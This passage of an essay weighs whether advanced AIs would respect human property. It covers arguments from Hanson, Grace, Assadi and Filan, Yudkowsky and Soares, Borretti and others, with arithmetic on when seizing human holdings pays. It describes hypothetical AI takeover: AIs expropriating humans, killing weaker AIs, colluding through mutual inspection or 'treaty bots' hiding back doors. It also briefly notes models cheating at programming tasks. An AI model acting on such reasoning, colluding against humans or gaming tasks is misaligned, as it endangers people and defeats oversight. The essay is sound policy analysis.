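Whether trade gives an AI reason to respect human property and contracts depends on what the AI is short of. Humans can live without AI chips but not without energy. If energy is the bottleneck, Salib and Goldstein write, the AI's incentive is to take over the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". Filan raised two further problems, and Salib conceded both. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee wages that humans can live on, and explaining a job to a human might take a very advanced AI more effort than the human's help was worth.

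Comparative advantage shows only that trade beats doing without trade, but a stronger party can also steal. Suppose Alice gains $200 a year by hiring Betty to do her tax return. At a discount factor of 0.95, hiring Betty every year forever is worth $4,000 to Alice. If Betty's house is worth more than that, and Alice could take it without expense or consequences, then the gains from hiring Betty don't give Alice sufficient reason to leave her in it.

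## The case from a shared legal order

Most of Betty's neighbors gain nothing from her work, yet they don't take her house. People also leave retirees' property alone, though retirees have no labor to sell. Some writers think that whatever protects retirees could also protect humans among much stronger AIs, even after the AIs stop needing human labor. In the expropriation condition, they expect L, the loss from others' reactions, to be large enough to deter expropriation even when c is zero.

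### Retiring to a law-abiding country

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares choosing future robots to choosing a new country. Someone who had to leave her own country would want a place that paid well for her skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. If she were retiring, she might stop caring about the pay, but she would care about the rest just as much. Hanson expects humans to be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable than people. He thought that two groups had missed the main point. When he asked his students in 2009 what sort of robots they would want in the future, most wanted them weak, stupid and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots needed the right values. The emigrant wouldn't look for a country with short and sickly inhabitants, or choose one by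 how its people answered questions about their values.

Hanson's argument depends on robots keeping the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. Suppose an AI and a human own shares in one power company, and a single register records both holdings. If a court removes the human's name from the register because AIs want the shares, the AI has reason to think its own shares are less secure. Hanson thinks that in a rich enough universe, the income from such property would buy humans a comfortable place, if not a central one.

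Many readers replied that robots would exterminate people. The next day Hanson, in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, asked why nobody does this to retirees or the idle rich, since everyone else could agree to do it. Organizing a majority takes a lot of effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Once a majority has done it, doing it again to another small group is easier, so everyone who takes part in the first round has more reason to fear the next. Victims who live and work among their attackers are also harder to rob, because they hear of the plan early and can retaliate or propose a different victim, and because their ruin hurts the people who deal with them.

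Hanson had made the same argument earlier, about computer copies of human minds, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but another group, such as blond people, might be attacked next week, and some short people have close friends who are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations, or masters and slaves. He therefore advised letting the copied minds live, work and borrow through the same institutions as everyone else. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he suggested starting with contracts for retirement and inheritance. If courts enforced these consistently for long enough, later generations would hesitate to break them, for fear of undermining the contracts their own society depended on.

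Katja Grace, who at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, worked out the mechanism in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with anyone a smaller group tries to dominate. Plotters who want to rob a minority must win over most of the large group at about the same time. Anyone they approach might report them, and risks punishment for keeping quiet. If the plot succeeds, the winners belong to a smaller group that has shown it will rob its weakest members. None of this requires human feelings, so it could also hold among AIs.

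But people also happen to be compassionate and conformist. Grace pointed out that the safety of the elderly is therefore weak evidence for the strength of law, because most people wouldn't rob them even if they could get away with it. She thought the treatment of criminals and hated minorities was a better test. Her impression was that the law protects such people badly, though much better than nothing, but she had not looked into it at length.

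### Why nobody seizes Alaska

The fullest statement of the argument is *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026) by Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Assadi argues that AIs should be able to earn wages, make contracts and own land, stocks and bonds as people do, because AIs with their own property would have something to lose if they overthrew the legal order.

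Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The law forbids the other forty-nine states to take it, but they have enough votes to amend the Constitution, and they would easily win a war. They refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the larger reason is that everyone else would wonder whose property was next. Frightened owners would also stop building, so the states that took the property would find less to buy with it. Russia's economy collapsed in this way after the Bolsheviks seized industry and grain.

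The gain from robbing Alaska would be surprisingly small. A trillion dollars shared among the other 340 million or so Americans comes to about $3,000 each. Someone with savings of $200,000 would lose more than that if the seizure knocked 1.5% off their value. (Assadi offers Alaska as a thought experiment, and it can't show which of the possible reasons does most of the work.)

Assadi calls secure property a focal point, meaning a solution that parties settle on because each expects the others to. Each owner needs only to see that everyone expects the rule "owners keep what they own" and that no other rule would be as easy to agree on. The rule can hold even among owners who don't like, trade with or fear one another. He therefore thinks humans could live safely as pure rentiers, on income from property and without working.

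He also denies that respect for property is a human instinct that AIs might lack. Hunter-gatherers typically make a skilled hunter share his kill. If ridicule and ostracism don't persuade him, the others may murder him. Large societies tolerate far more inequality, so their property rules must come from the needs of large societies. This seems to conflict with Gintis's claim that private property has roots in animal territoriality, though a band that shares meat may still defend its hunting grounds.

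Assadi illustrates the fear of being next with Martin Niemöller, the German pastor remembered for the lines that begin "First they came". Niemöller at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes that you protect yourself by not violating the rights of others. But Niemöller learned this only after the persecution had begun. Fear of being next prevents a first seizure only if the people who could stop it foresee further seizures, which AIs might do better than he did.

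### How much fear would be enough

A little arithmetic shows how strong the fear has to be. Suppose humans own a share s of all property and AIs own the rest. The AIs seize the human share at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Afterward, each AI faces an extra chance q, every year, of losing everything in a later seizure. An AI with a discount factor of d is worse off if

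q > ((1 − d)/d) × (s/(1 − s)).

| Human share of all property | What each AI gains | Extra yearly danger that cancels the gain (d = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 5.3% |

If humans own a hundredth of everything, AIs should leave it alone even if seizing it would add only a one-in-1,900 yearly risk to their own holdings. If humans own half, the added risk must be about one in nineteen to deter seizure. Patient AIs need less deterring because they care more about losing their own property later. At d = 0.99, the added risk needed in the middle row falls from 0.6% to 0.11%.

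Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because they would earn more than people and invest their earnings. The argument would then be strongest later on, when humans would have little left worth taking, and weakest while humans still own a large share and AIs are already strong enough to take it.

The table assumes that every AI runs the same added risk. Daniel Filan doubted this in his February 2026 interview with Assadi, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. An American can easily imagine himself in an Alaskan's place, but an AI that does valuable work might see no similarity between itself and a human who produces nothing.

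Assadi answered by supposing there are weak AIs of type A, middling ones of type B and strong ones of type C. If the stronger AIs rob humans, type A will see that it is now the weakest group and could be robbed next. Filan replied that type A still does useful work, so an obvious place to stop is after cutting out those who produce nothing. Assadi responded that type A will one day become useless too, while still owning its savings, and will then be in the same position the humans had been in. A rule that only workers may own things is therefore bad for anyone who expects to stop being useful.

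This is a good answer as long as AIs expect to be replaced. Filan pointed out that progress might end once AIs do as much with each atom as physics allows. Assadi thought that was far off, and that changing fashions or ways of organizing firms could make an AI obsolete even then. AIs that someone could keep upgrading would have less to fear. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan thought that would be harder because engineers can design AIs to accept upgrades, while nobody designed the human brain. An AI might also find an easier way to protect itself than protecting everyone, such as spending its savings before it became obsolete or giving them to its successor.

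### A strike by the weaker AIs

Assadi thinks that even AIs that were sure they would never become obsolete would have to worry about the AIs they employ and trade with. Filan gave an example in which the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. If the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might fear for their own property and refuse to work, or refuse to work for the same wages, which Assadi called a sort of general strike.

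The weaker AIs could deter seizure without a total strike. If their wages make up 40% of all income and they demand 5% more to cover the new risk, their employers lose about 2% of all income every year. Seizing human property would lose the employers money if it yielded less than that. As in the table, humans would be safer as their share shrank, but only while the stronger AIs still needed the weaker ones.

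Filan objected that AIs can copy themselves. If the United States conquered Alaska, it would gain land but no extra Americans to work it. If the best AIs killed the weaker ones, they could run copies of themselves on the seized computers and replace the lost workers with better ones. AIs would then gain more from robbery than people ever have, and a strike would be less of a threat.

Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land. Weak AIs that knew an attack was coming might blow up their own data center and leave nothing to steal. He added that the best economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, so anyone who killed the current ones would have to replace them. Filan thought people would make valuable computers harder to break, and the two agreed the question was open.

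Assadi's point about small models helps his case less than it seems to. It means that the strong would gain little by killing the weaker AIs, but the more obvious that is, the less reason those AIs have to fear sharing the humans' fate. A strike needs workers who are useful enough to hurt their employers by stopping work, yet worried enough about their own property to do it. That worry would have to come from expecting to be replaced one day.

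### Amazon and the ice-cream seller

Assadi accepts that AIs will keep to the existing rules only if they would lose more than they gained by moving to another focal point. He considers three alternatives to the present order. In the first, a single superintelligence owns everything. In the second, only those with superhuman skill at coordination (making and keeping agreements) can own property. In the third, all AIs can own property and no human can.

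Assadi's argument does not apply to a single AI that can kill everyone and rebuild the economy alone, because nobody would be left to take fright and the AI would need no one else's work. This does not worry him much because he thinks such a sudden rise is unlikely. He gives a 5–10% chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own programs faster and faster without needing more chips. He expects AIs to stay worse than people at some tasks for a good while after they become better at others, so he expects them to build up property inside the human system before human labor becomes worthless.

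AIs with superhuman coordination could agree to rob humans and trust one another not to go further. Assadi doubts that they would trust one another so completely, since even perfectly rational parties hide information and struggle to commit to future behavior. But a large gap in skill might be enough for AIs to deny humans property rights, as humans do to ants. He borrows Grace's answer that people don't trade with ants because they can't talk to them, whereas AIs can talk to humans. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if people could explain the job and the pay.

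Filan thought AIs might find humans nearly as hard to deal with as humans find ants. A future economy could rest on arrangements that no person could understand, as no ant understands a joint-stock company. Assadi said such gaps in understanding are already common among people. A man selling ice cream on a beach may know nothing of Amazon's corporate structure, and ten years of lessons might not help, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. He understands enough of the system to own a cart and sell from it. Assadi added that this holds only if both parties began in the same system of property. He thinks the victims of the worst colonial conquests lacked this shared starting point.

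The seller's example shows that a party can own things without understanding much. But it doesn't show that a weak party is safe from a strong one, because if Amazon's staff stole the cart, the police would come, backed by a government that Amazon can't defeat. The closer comparison is between the seller and that government, which could take his cart by passing a law. Assadi's reason why it doesn't is the same one he gives for Alaska.

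The two also disagreed about animals. Filan said that pigs understand not wanting to be killed, yet people kill them, even though people might soon want stronger AIs to spare the weak. Assadi replied that pigs don't reciprocate, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them, whereas AIs will certainly expect stronger AIs to come along. He granted that he might have to become a vegetarian again.

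### The line between humans and AIs

The simplest rival rule is that AIs own things and humans don't. Assadi replies that the world contains many natural dividing lines, that most of them don't lead to war, and that wars rarely end in extermination. He also sees no particular reason for the coalitions to be AIs against humans, since each side could include both.

Assadi thinks the line would matter most if humans drew it first, by denying AIs any rights. Slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing of free people. In 1804, for instance, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the ruler of newly independent Haiti, ordered the killing of the French who remained there. So for Assadi, giving AIs property leaves them with something to lose and removes a grievance that all of them would share.

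Grace's account of law suggests that a first robbery frightens the robbers only if they can't tell where the robbing will end. If a boundary that everyone recognizes sets the victims apart, and no other boundary is as clear, the robbery looks like a special case and everyone outside that boundary can relax. Grace therefore thought it would be terrible to have one set of laws for robots and another for people. She hoped for many kinds of robots, and mixtures of human and machine, so that nobody could say exactly where the weak group began. Trade and friendship between the groups would blur the boundary further.

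A shared law can remove the legal boundary between humans and AIs, but the physical differences are harder to remove. Humans have bodies, need food and can't copy themselves, so a statute could easily single them out. Filan's distinction between those who produce and those who don't would separate nearly the same groups. How well a shared legal order protects humans may therefore depend less on whether AIs fear for property in general than on whether they believe a seizure would be limited to humans' property.

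### Who would build an AI that keeps its own wages?

AIs can have a stake in the legal order only if someone makes them and lets them own things. A company that pays for training seems to have little reason to build an AI that can leave and keep its wages. Assadi sees an advantage in this, because companies would have to train AIs that want to hand over some of their pay, which would give the companies a commercial reason to learn how to give AIs the goals they intend.

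Filan thought the risk of a violent revolt would give companies that reason anyway. Assadi answered that a revolt threatens everyone, so each company bears only part of the danger it creates. When Virginia's legislature debated abolition after Nat Turner's slave rebellion, someone compared slavery to tiger farming, which might profit the farmer while endangering his neighbors. If AIs could keep their wages, though, a company that trained them badly would lose its own money.

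Filan also thought the proposal was circular. A company that can make an AI give its earnings away can probably make it do anything else the company wants, and then humans don't need property rights to protect them. Assadi agreed that property rights would matter much less if such control lasted forever, but he doesn't expect it to last. He thinks the first AIs will be easy to align, but companies will copy and alter them over many generations, and their values will drift. The legal order would then protect humans. If the first AIs turned out to be hard to align, companies couldn't recover their costs and would stop building them, so the policy would work as a pause on AI development. As a compromise, the law could give the company a share of the AI's earnings.

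AIs that hand over most of their wages to companies accumulate little property, so they have little reason to defend property rights. But the stake in property that is supposed to restrain later AIs would have to build up while the companies were still collecting most of the AIs' wages.

### When one breach sets off others

Filan also worried that even if no AI has good reason to rob humans, one may do it anyway. Suppose each AI independently has a 0.5% chance of trying, and that once one has started, the others have less reason to hold back. The chance that at least one tries is 63% with 200 AIs and more than 99% with a thousand.

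Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He replied that AIs might police one another, because a thief would damage a system they all use. He thought the United States should have done the same in the early nineteenth century, when white settlers were invading Cherokee land. It didn't, and under President Andrew Jackson it also broke its own treaties with the Cherokees. Assadi blamed racism and a lack of police, and thought the decision hurt the country more than it helped, since other tribes then had little reason to trust its offers. But in that case the government that should have stopped the theft took part in it.

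The chain reaction is awkward for Assadi's side because its own argument relies on a version of it, in which AIs spare humans out of fear that one seizure would lead to many. If that fear is justified, a single reckless AI could bring down the whole order. But if the order can survive one breach, a careful AI can rob humans without much risk to itself. The best case for humans is in between, where other AIs stop a lone thief at once and trust collapses only after a seizure that most AIs supported. That requires AIs that are willing to spend resources on enforcement when the victims are human.

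Filan asked Assadi how likely extinction or human slavery would be if the world took Assadi's advice. Assadi estimated roughly 5 to 10%, and perhaps twice that if the world didn't. Much of the remaining risk came from a case his proposal can't address, in which one AI, or a tightly coordinated group of them, quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy and no longer depends on it. He also said the argument fails for AIs that hate humans, as it failed for the Cherokees under Jackson. Even without a catastrophe, he expected wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property in them.

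### Taxpayers and pensioners

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by way of taxes in *Give AIs a stake in the future*. He argues that because AIs will outcompete people at work, everything humans hope for from the future depends on present laws surviving, whether they hope to live on shares or on a public income funded by taxing AIs. He compares this to the relationship between workers and the old. An American with a six-figure salary pays about 20% of it to older people, most of them strangers and some of them millionaires. She pays because the alternatives are to become an outlaw or to leave the country where her business is doing well, not because she loves them.

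She might well do one or the other if the rate were 99%, or if the law forbade her to work. Patel therefore wants humans to keep the terms bearable for AIs and to honor contracts with them. He thinks humans start in a strong position because they own the computers, capital and factories. An AI company could build its own civilization in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing car plants and buying power from people. AIs that stayed within the law would then outcompete those that left, unless the law burdened them too heavily.

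This explains why a single taxpayer doesn't leave. But taxpayers who dislike a tax can also try to change the law. A reader objected under Patel's post that AIs wouldn't need to go into exile if they could legally change the system from within. The reader could think of few or no groups that had lost all their economic power but kept their political power. Pensioners have kept their political power because they vote in large numbers and most workers expect to be old one day. Humans might keep the vote for a time, but no AI will expect to become human, so AIs won't have the reason to support humans that workers have to support pensioners.

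Cutting pensions also causes less alarm than confiscating property. Legislatures raise retirement ages and trim benefits fairly often, and shareholders don't take it as a sign that their shares are next. They would if the same legislature confiscated the pensioners' houses. So the fear that protects Alaska might protect a human's land or shares, but it would do much less to protect a public income funded by taxes on AIs. People who owned nothing when superintelligence arrived would have only that income to live on.

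## The case that rules bind only among the strong

Some writers expect AIs to see human property as a different kind of thing from their own, much as shareholders see other people's pensions. AIs could then strictly honor property and contracts among themselves while ignoring human claims, and no AI would think less of another for doing so. If so, L in the expropriation condition is close to zero, because the rules still protect everyone whose reaction could hurt the strong.

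### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume argued that people keep rules of property only because they are useful. He tested this by imagining situations in which the rules would be useless. If nature gave everyone all they wanted, nobody would bother to mark off a field. In a besieged city, starving people would take food wherever they found it, and Hume did not think they would be doing wrong.

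Hume imagined people sharing the world with a species of rational creatures too weak, in body and mind, ever to resist or to make anyone feel their resentment. People would have a duty to be humane and treat these creatures gently, but they would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote.

Hume's creatures are rational, so they could presumably follow the terms of a sale as well as Assadi's ice-cream seller does. This doesn't help them, because nobody suffers any consequences for robbing them. Hume also assumed that the strong could get whatever they wanted by giving orders, so they wouldn't lose any trade by robbing the weak either. That assumption is less safe because, as Olson pointed out, people who expect to lose their harvest grow less. Hume's creatures are incapable of all resistance,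 but for his assumption to hold, that has to include working slowly. His conclusion is strongest where the weak produce nothing the strong want, which is the position skeptics expect humans to end up in.

Hume thought people plainly stood in this position toward animals. Of American Indians, he wrote only that Europeans' great superiority had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and that they threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. This is a bad sign for anyone who depends on the gentleness of the strong, which was the one thing Hume thought the weak would still be owed.

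Hume treated women as an exception. Men acting together had the strength to keep women from owning anything, and in many nations they did, but he thought women could usually break up the alliance by winning over individual men. So a weak group may gain rights if it has friends among the strong. Katja Grace hoped for something similar when she suggested that friendships would blur the line between humans and robots.

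Hume described justice as spreading from the family to a society, and then to several societies that deal with one another, as people discover what they can gain from each other. At every stage, the rules apply only within the group. Hume wrote only about the group growing, but if mutual advantage determines who belongs to it, people who stop being useful can be excluded again.

### The hen and the mice

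Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reason in a similar way about AIs in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They aren't sure there would be several AIs. One might get far ahead of the rest, or several might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. Even if there are many AIs with something like laws, they argue, two AIs can agree to leave each other's things alone unless they strike a bargain, without also agreeing that humans own most of the Earth, and both gain by leaving that out.

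An AI might worry that if it robbed humans, other AIs would take it for a thief and refuse to deal with it. Yudkowsky and Soares think they wouldn't, any more than someone who saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn would call him a thief. The man has a group-bounded reputation, meaning a good name that depends only on how he treats members of a group, in this case other people. (How far human reputations really work this way is an empirical question.)

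The hen never had a legal claim to the eggs, though. Her example shows that rules that have always excluded someone can last without worrying anyone they protect. Assadi's argument is about a change from rules that include humans to rules that don't. A man who keeps hens won't mind if his neighbor collects eggs, but he will mind if the police let a stranger take them from his neighbor's barn.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's other example, the mice do start out with legal title. Someone founds a city where mice make all the big decisions, perhaps by running over a board with options written on it. The mice also own most of the property, and the law requires people to use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the people would end up with almost all the power, and they think one can predict this without knowing the day of the revolution or the form of the next government.

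It's hard to disagree about the mice, partly because they can't run anything. People would have to write the options on the board, so they would govern the city from the first day. Human owners might come close to this if superintelligent advisers wrote all their options for them. But an owner doesn't lose her property just because she can't manage it. A baby who inherits a house can't read the deed, yet a court will punish a trustee who steals it from her. The court is stronger than the trustee, and every judge was once a child, but nobody with power over the city was ever a mouse.

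How much the mice own also matters. Suppose they own 90% of the city, and the people seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Everyone becomes ten times richer. At a discount factor of 0.95, people would regret this only if it gave each of them a more than 47% chance per year of losing everything in a later seizure. If the mice owned more than 95%, people would not regret it however high that risk was.

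The mouse city is therefore a fair picture of a time when AIs are already stronger but humans still own nearly everything. It fits less well once AIs own most things, which Assadi expects to happen. *dos capital*, an essay on wealth after advanced AI, goes further and predicts that AIs with the right to own capital will end up controlling all of it.

### Agreements that humans can't join

The seizure of human property would frighten an AI only if it couldn't tell what the other AIs would do next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have ways of finding out. They might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Two AIs might also supervise the building of a third that both trusted to represent their joint interests. Humans couldn't take part, because they could neither design a trustworthy mind nor tell an honest proposal from a fraudulent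 one. An AI might therefore confirm that its partner would rob humans but never AIs, and no longer fear being robbed itself.

Assadi disputes this, as he must, because his argument relies on that worry. He points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so handing over a copy of one's program may not prove much. He finds the jointly built AI, which he calls a treaty bot, the most intriguing of these ideas. But one party could hide a back door in it while building it, and a less skilled party might not be able to inspect it properly.

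Filan thought AIs would at least be much easier to examine than people, because engineers can log everything an AI trained on and look at all of its artificial neurons. AIs might also run accurate simulations of one another. Assadi agreed that this would be useful, since before starting a business with someone, anyone would like to run that person through a thousand simulated situations to see whether he committed fraud. He added that people could do the same with a digital copy of a human mind.

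Each AI would need to know that its partner, and whatever the partner later becomes or builds, will keep drawing the line between humans and AIs, even when it would gain by excluding some AIs too. Seeing that the partner has no plan to rob other AIs today isn't enough. Assadi's remark about less skilled parties also applies to weak AIs. An AI that can't inspect a stronger one is in the position Yudkowsky and Soares describe for humans, and has reason to be afraid when the strong start taking things. Mutual inspection could therefore reassure a group of the strongest AIs while leaving everyone else as worried as before. Whether that protected humans would depend on how much the strongest AIs needed the rest.

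The strong might also differ from the weak in kind, as humans differ from ants in having language and contracts. Filan said it would be a crazy coincidence if humans already had every possible great advance in coordination. Assadi answered that an AI that has made one such leap may expect later AIs to make the next, and so won't want a rule that takes everything from those left behind. Filan granted that exactly one leap remaining was about as unlikely as none remaining. But he noted that people have made the leap that ants haven't, and still take what they like from animals.

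### Whether pigs are a fair test

Assadi replied to Filan that pigs don't reciprocate, and the same applies to other animals. Wild hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and the only reason chickens don't is that they are too weak. There was never a general peace among animals for humans to break. If there had been, Assadi thought, many more people might be vegetarian, though he admitted he had no idea what would happen in such a world.

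Filan pointed out that Assadi's argument doesn't need humans to reciprocate. AIs are supposed to spare humans, whatever the humans do, because they hope stronger AIs will spare them. Assadi answered that humans who attacked AIs couldn't expect this restraint, so the behavior of the weak matters somewhat.

Assadi also replied that most people, unlike AIs, have never expected to be at the mercy of something stronger. People who work on the risks of AI have thought about that prospect more than almost anyone, so their behavior is a rough test of whether it makes a difference. Filan's impression was that they are vegetarian more often than the general public, but that most of them still eat meat. This is weak evidence, because it is one man's impression and these people may doubt that any AI will care what they ate. Still, few groups come closer to the position Assadi expects AIs to be in, and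 fear of a stronger party hasn't been enough to make most of these people give up meat.

Assadi also objected to the idea that AIs would want humans for the matter in their bodies. People eat pigs because pork is unusually good food, and most of the matter that humans control isn't in their bodies anyway. This is less reassuring about property, because AIs that want matter could take everything else people own, some of which, as Filan noted, people need to stay alive. The two also discussed sloths, which hardly anybody wants to eat. Assadi thought people were mostly trying to help sloths, but loggers still clear the forests where they live. Assadi answered that sloths can't understand land ownership or negotiate for a reserve.

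### What conquerors left in place

Yudkowsky and Soares add that until fairly recently people didn't respect the property of humans from other cultures. Assadi thinks this sort of claim is exaggerated. He told Filan that after Spain conquered Mexico, the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The princes of Hyderabad held their lands under British rule and lost them only in 1948, after the British had left. By Assadi's account, the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead. But these conquerors had a use for the people they spared, since local rulers made a country easier to govern and farmers paid taxes. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how conquerors would treat people who have nothing to offer. Conquerors could also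 do great harm without taking everything. Thomas Jefferson planned to teach American Indians modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to press them into selling the rest. Assadi called this economically rational, though he didn't call it just.

Assadi concedes one case, the British colonization of Tasmania, which he describes as the most plausible example of a total expropriation that clearly served the people who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off about 12,000 years ago, and they had lost much of their technology and had no government that could negotiate. Settlers killed many of them in a colonial war, and the authorities moved the few who remained to a penal colony, where they gradually died. (Some descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters survive.) Assadi gives two reasons to think that humans won't share their fate. The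 gap in ability was enormous, and the two peoples had never belonged to one system of property. When Filan remarked that AIs would presumably be that far ahead at some point, Assadi agreed, but said that by then humans and AIs would have shared a system for ages. His case therefore rests on the shared system. The Cherokees lost their land even though they had gone some way toward sharing one, having adopted modern farming and a government modeled on the American one.

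### Owners who control nothing

The strong party might also be a small group of people who control the AIs. Some investors expect their shares in AI companies to buy them moons or whole galaxies, and worry about everyone who has no shares. Scott Alexander makes fun of this worry in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks the future most likely holds either annihilation or unlimited plenty, with a "tiny shoreline" between them on which a few oligarchs own everything. Even under the oligarchs, he writes, most people would be fine, because Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so at worst they would own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Most people would then depend on a pledge rather than a right, much as the weaker party in Hume's account depends on gentle treatment.

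Alexander does think property might survive. AI companies write specifications for how their models should behave, and future AIs might follow them in the spirit the companies intended. The specifications would probably require an AI to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some kind of board. A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey him alone would need the cooperation of the staff who train it, and would risk prison. Superintelligence might therefore arrive before anyone had time to replace the present system of government and business, and money could keep its value.

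Critics doubt several steps of this argument. Existing specifications deal mostly with how a chatbot should treat its users, and models trained on them still cheat at programming tasks. A chief executive with a superintelligence on his side would be very unlikely to resign because the board cited its legal right to dismiss him. A whole company might use the AI for its own benefit and exclude the rest of the world. Its leaders could then divide everything among themselves and carefully honor that agreement because each could hurt the others, while shareholders outside the agreement would have no way to enforce their claims. Even an AI that tried to do what was best for humanity would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

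Alexander's law-abiding AI would not protect owners from a state that took their property by law, either. Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), expects the state to use that power. He assumes that AI does all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply, so machines make up the whole economy. The state is above the machines, and because it enforces property rights, it can change those rights. A thin layer of shareholders, who don't work, fight or govern, is in between.

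In one scenario, a state at war wants privately owned factories. The owners sue, but they have no army, and their wealth consists of pieces of paper that the state has agreed to honor. The state arrests them and changes the names in the ownership database. The AI that runs the arms maker Raytheon keeps building missiles under a new board of generals and members of Congress.

States that respect property do better than states that confiscate it, which is the obvious objection to this case. Borretti answers that this has been true because states needed people, who work less hard when they expect the state to rob them. Obedient AIs would keep working after a seizure, as bees do after the beekeeper takes the honey. In the terms of the expropriation condition, the state would lose nothing by seizing property, because its dealings with the owners were worth nothing to it and the workers wouldn't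 react. A collapse like Russia's after 1917 would not follow, because nobody whose work mattered would be afraid.

Borretti's argument depends on AIs owning nothing and not caring who gives them orders. Assadi wants to change that. An AI that owned shares would have reason to worry if the state canceled other people's. But while the first wage-earning AIs were still handing most of their wages to companies, they would behave much like Borretti's bees if the state seized those companies.

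The essay is weaker on politics. Borretti says that the rich have far less political power than people suppose, calls this the crux, and admits that he probably won't convince anyone of it in one post. Legislators and generals may own shares too, which would give them a reason to hesitate. He also grants that, because of comparative advantage, an economy in which humans work alongside AIs might outdo one run by AIs alone. Such a state would still need people, and would have to consider the risk of frightening them. He doubts this will happen, and invites someone to argue for it rigorously.

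He doesn't expect the officials to keep what they take. A government that lets AIs make its decisions can respond to an attack before a rival's human leaders are awake, so governments that keep humans in charge lose. In the end, the leaders would have little real control, because they would choose from options written by AIs that already knew what they would say.

Humans might still live comfortably, as pets do. Borretti says that many people who build AI would welcome this, and quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as an example. The quotation doesn't really support him, because Ball didn't mention living in anyone's care. He was describing a last flowering of human greatness before machines become the main actors, which he said he didn't necessarily expect. Borretti objects to living like a pet because even well-treated pets have no say in when they are put down.

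## Whether cheating outsiders damages standing among insiders

A good test of the skeptics' claim is whether a man's neighbors trust him less after he cheats outsiders out of property that everyone can see was theirs. If they do, L in the expropriation condition is above zero even though his victims can't retaliate. The fact that nobody thinks less of a man for taking his hen's eggs is weaker evidence, because hens never owned anything.

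In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of failing to repay a loan. The English merchants gathered and attacked the Flemings. They dragged out the lender and five others, beat them and put them in the stocks, then robbed the rest, taking the silver cups from their table. The economic historian Avner Greif recounts this in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a study of how medieval merchants kept their goods safe abroad. In 1283 King Edward I complained that poor protection was discouraging foreign merchants from coming to England, which harmed the whole kingdom. But that loss was spread across the kingdom, so the merchants who robbed the Flemings bore very little of it.

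### Reputations that stop at the border

Suppose a merchant makes a profit of 1 a year from each of thirty townsmen and 1 a year from a foreigner, whom he could cheat out of 25. At a discount factor of 0.95, each customer's business is worth 20 to him, so cheating is profitable if only the foreigner stops dealing with him. If one townsman also stops, the merchant loses 40 and cheating is unprofitable.

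Very few insiders need to react when a merchant cheats a foreigner, but each of them has to hear of it, mind it, and have something the merchant wants. The foreigner may sail home before he can tell anyone. A townsman who does hear would lose profit by refusing to deal with the merchant, so he has little reason to refuse unless he expects to be cheated next. If the merchant has dealt honestly with his neighbors for twenty years while cheating foreigners, that record would suggest the townsman is safe. The townsman might also refuse because his friends would drop him if he didn't, but this requires that enough of his friends mind the cheating.

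Milgrom, North and Weingast show that a person's standing in a group can serve as a bond for his honesty toward every other member, even when any two members rarely meet. Reputation can therefore support trade in a community too large for everyone to deal with everyone else, but the bond covers only his honesty toward members.

Some communities have written different rules for insiders and outsiders into law. Deuteronomy 23 forbids Israelites to charge interest on a loan to a brother but allows them to charge it to a foreigner. This is much milder than the riot in Boston, since a foreigner who agreed to pay interest had not been cheated. Still, a lender could apply both rules openly and remain in good standing. The sociologist Max Weber thought early economies generally worked this way. Custom forbade people to bargain hard within the clan or village, but let them pursue any gain they could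 from outsiders. As markets spread, in his account, people became more calculating with neighbors and somewhat more restrained with strangers. If strangers gained protection because people wanted their business, c explains that protection rather than L.

### A ruler and two groups

A ruler can also pay insiders not to resist when he robs others. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights against a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) uses a laboratory version of Weingast's game. When the ruler robs group A in that version, A loses 6, but the ruler gets only 3 because the robbery destroys the other half. He gives 1 of the 3 to group B. Each group that resists pays 1, and the robbery fails only if both resist.

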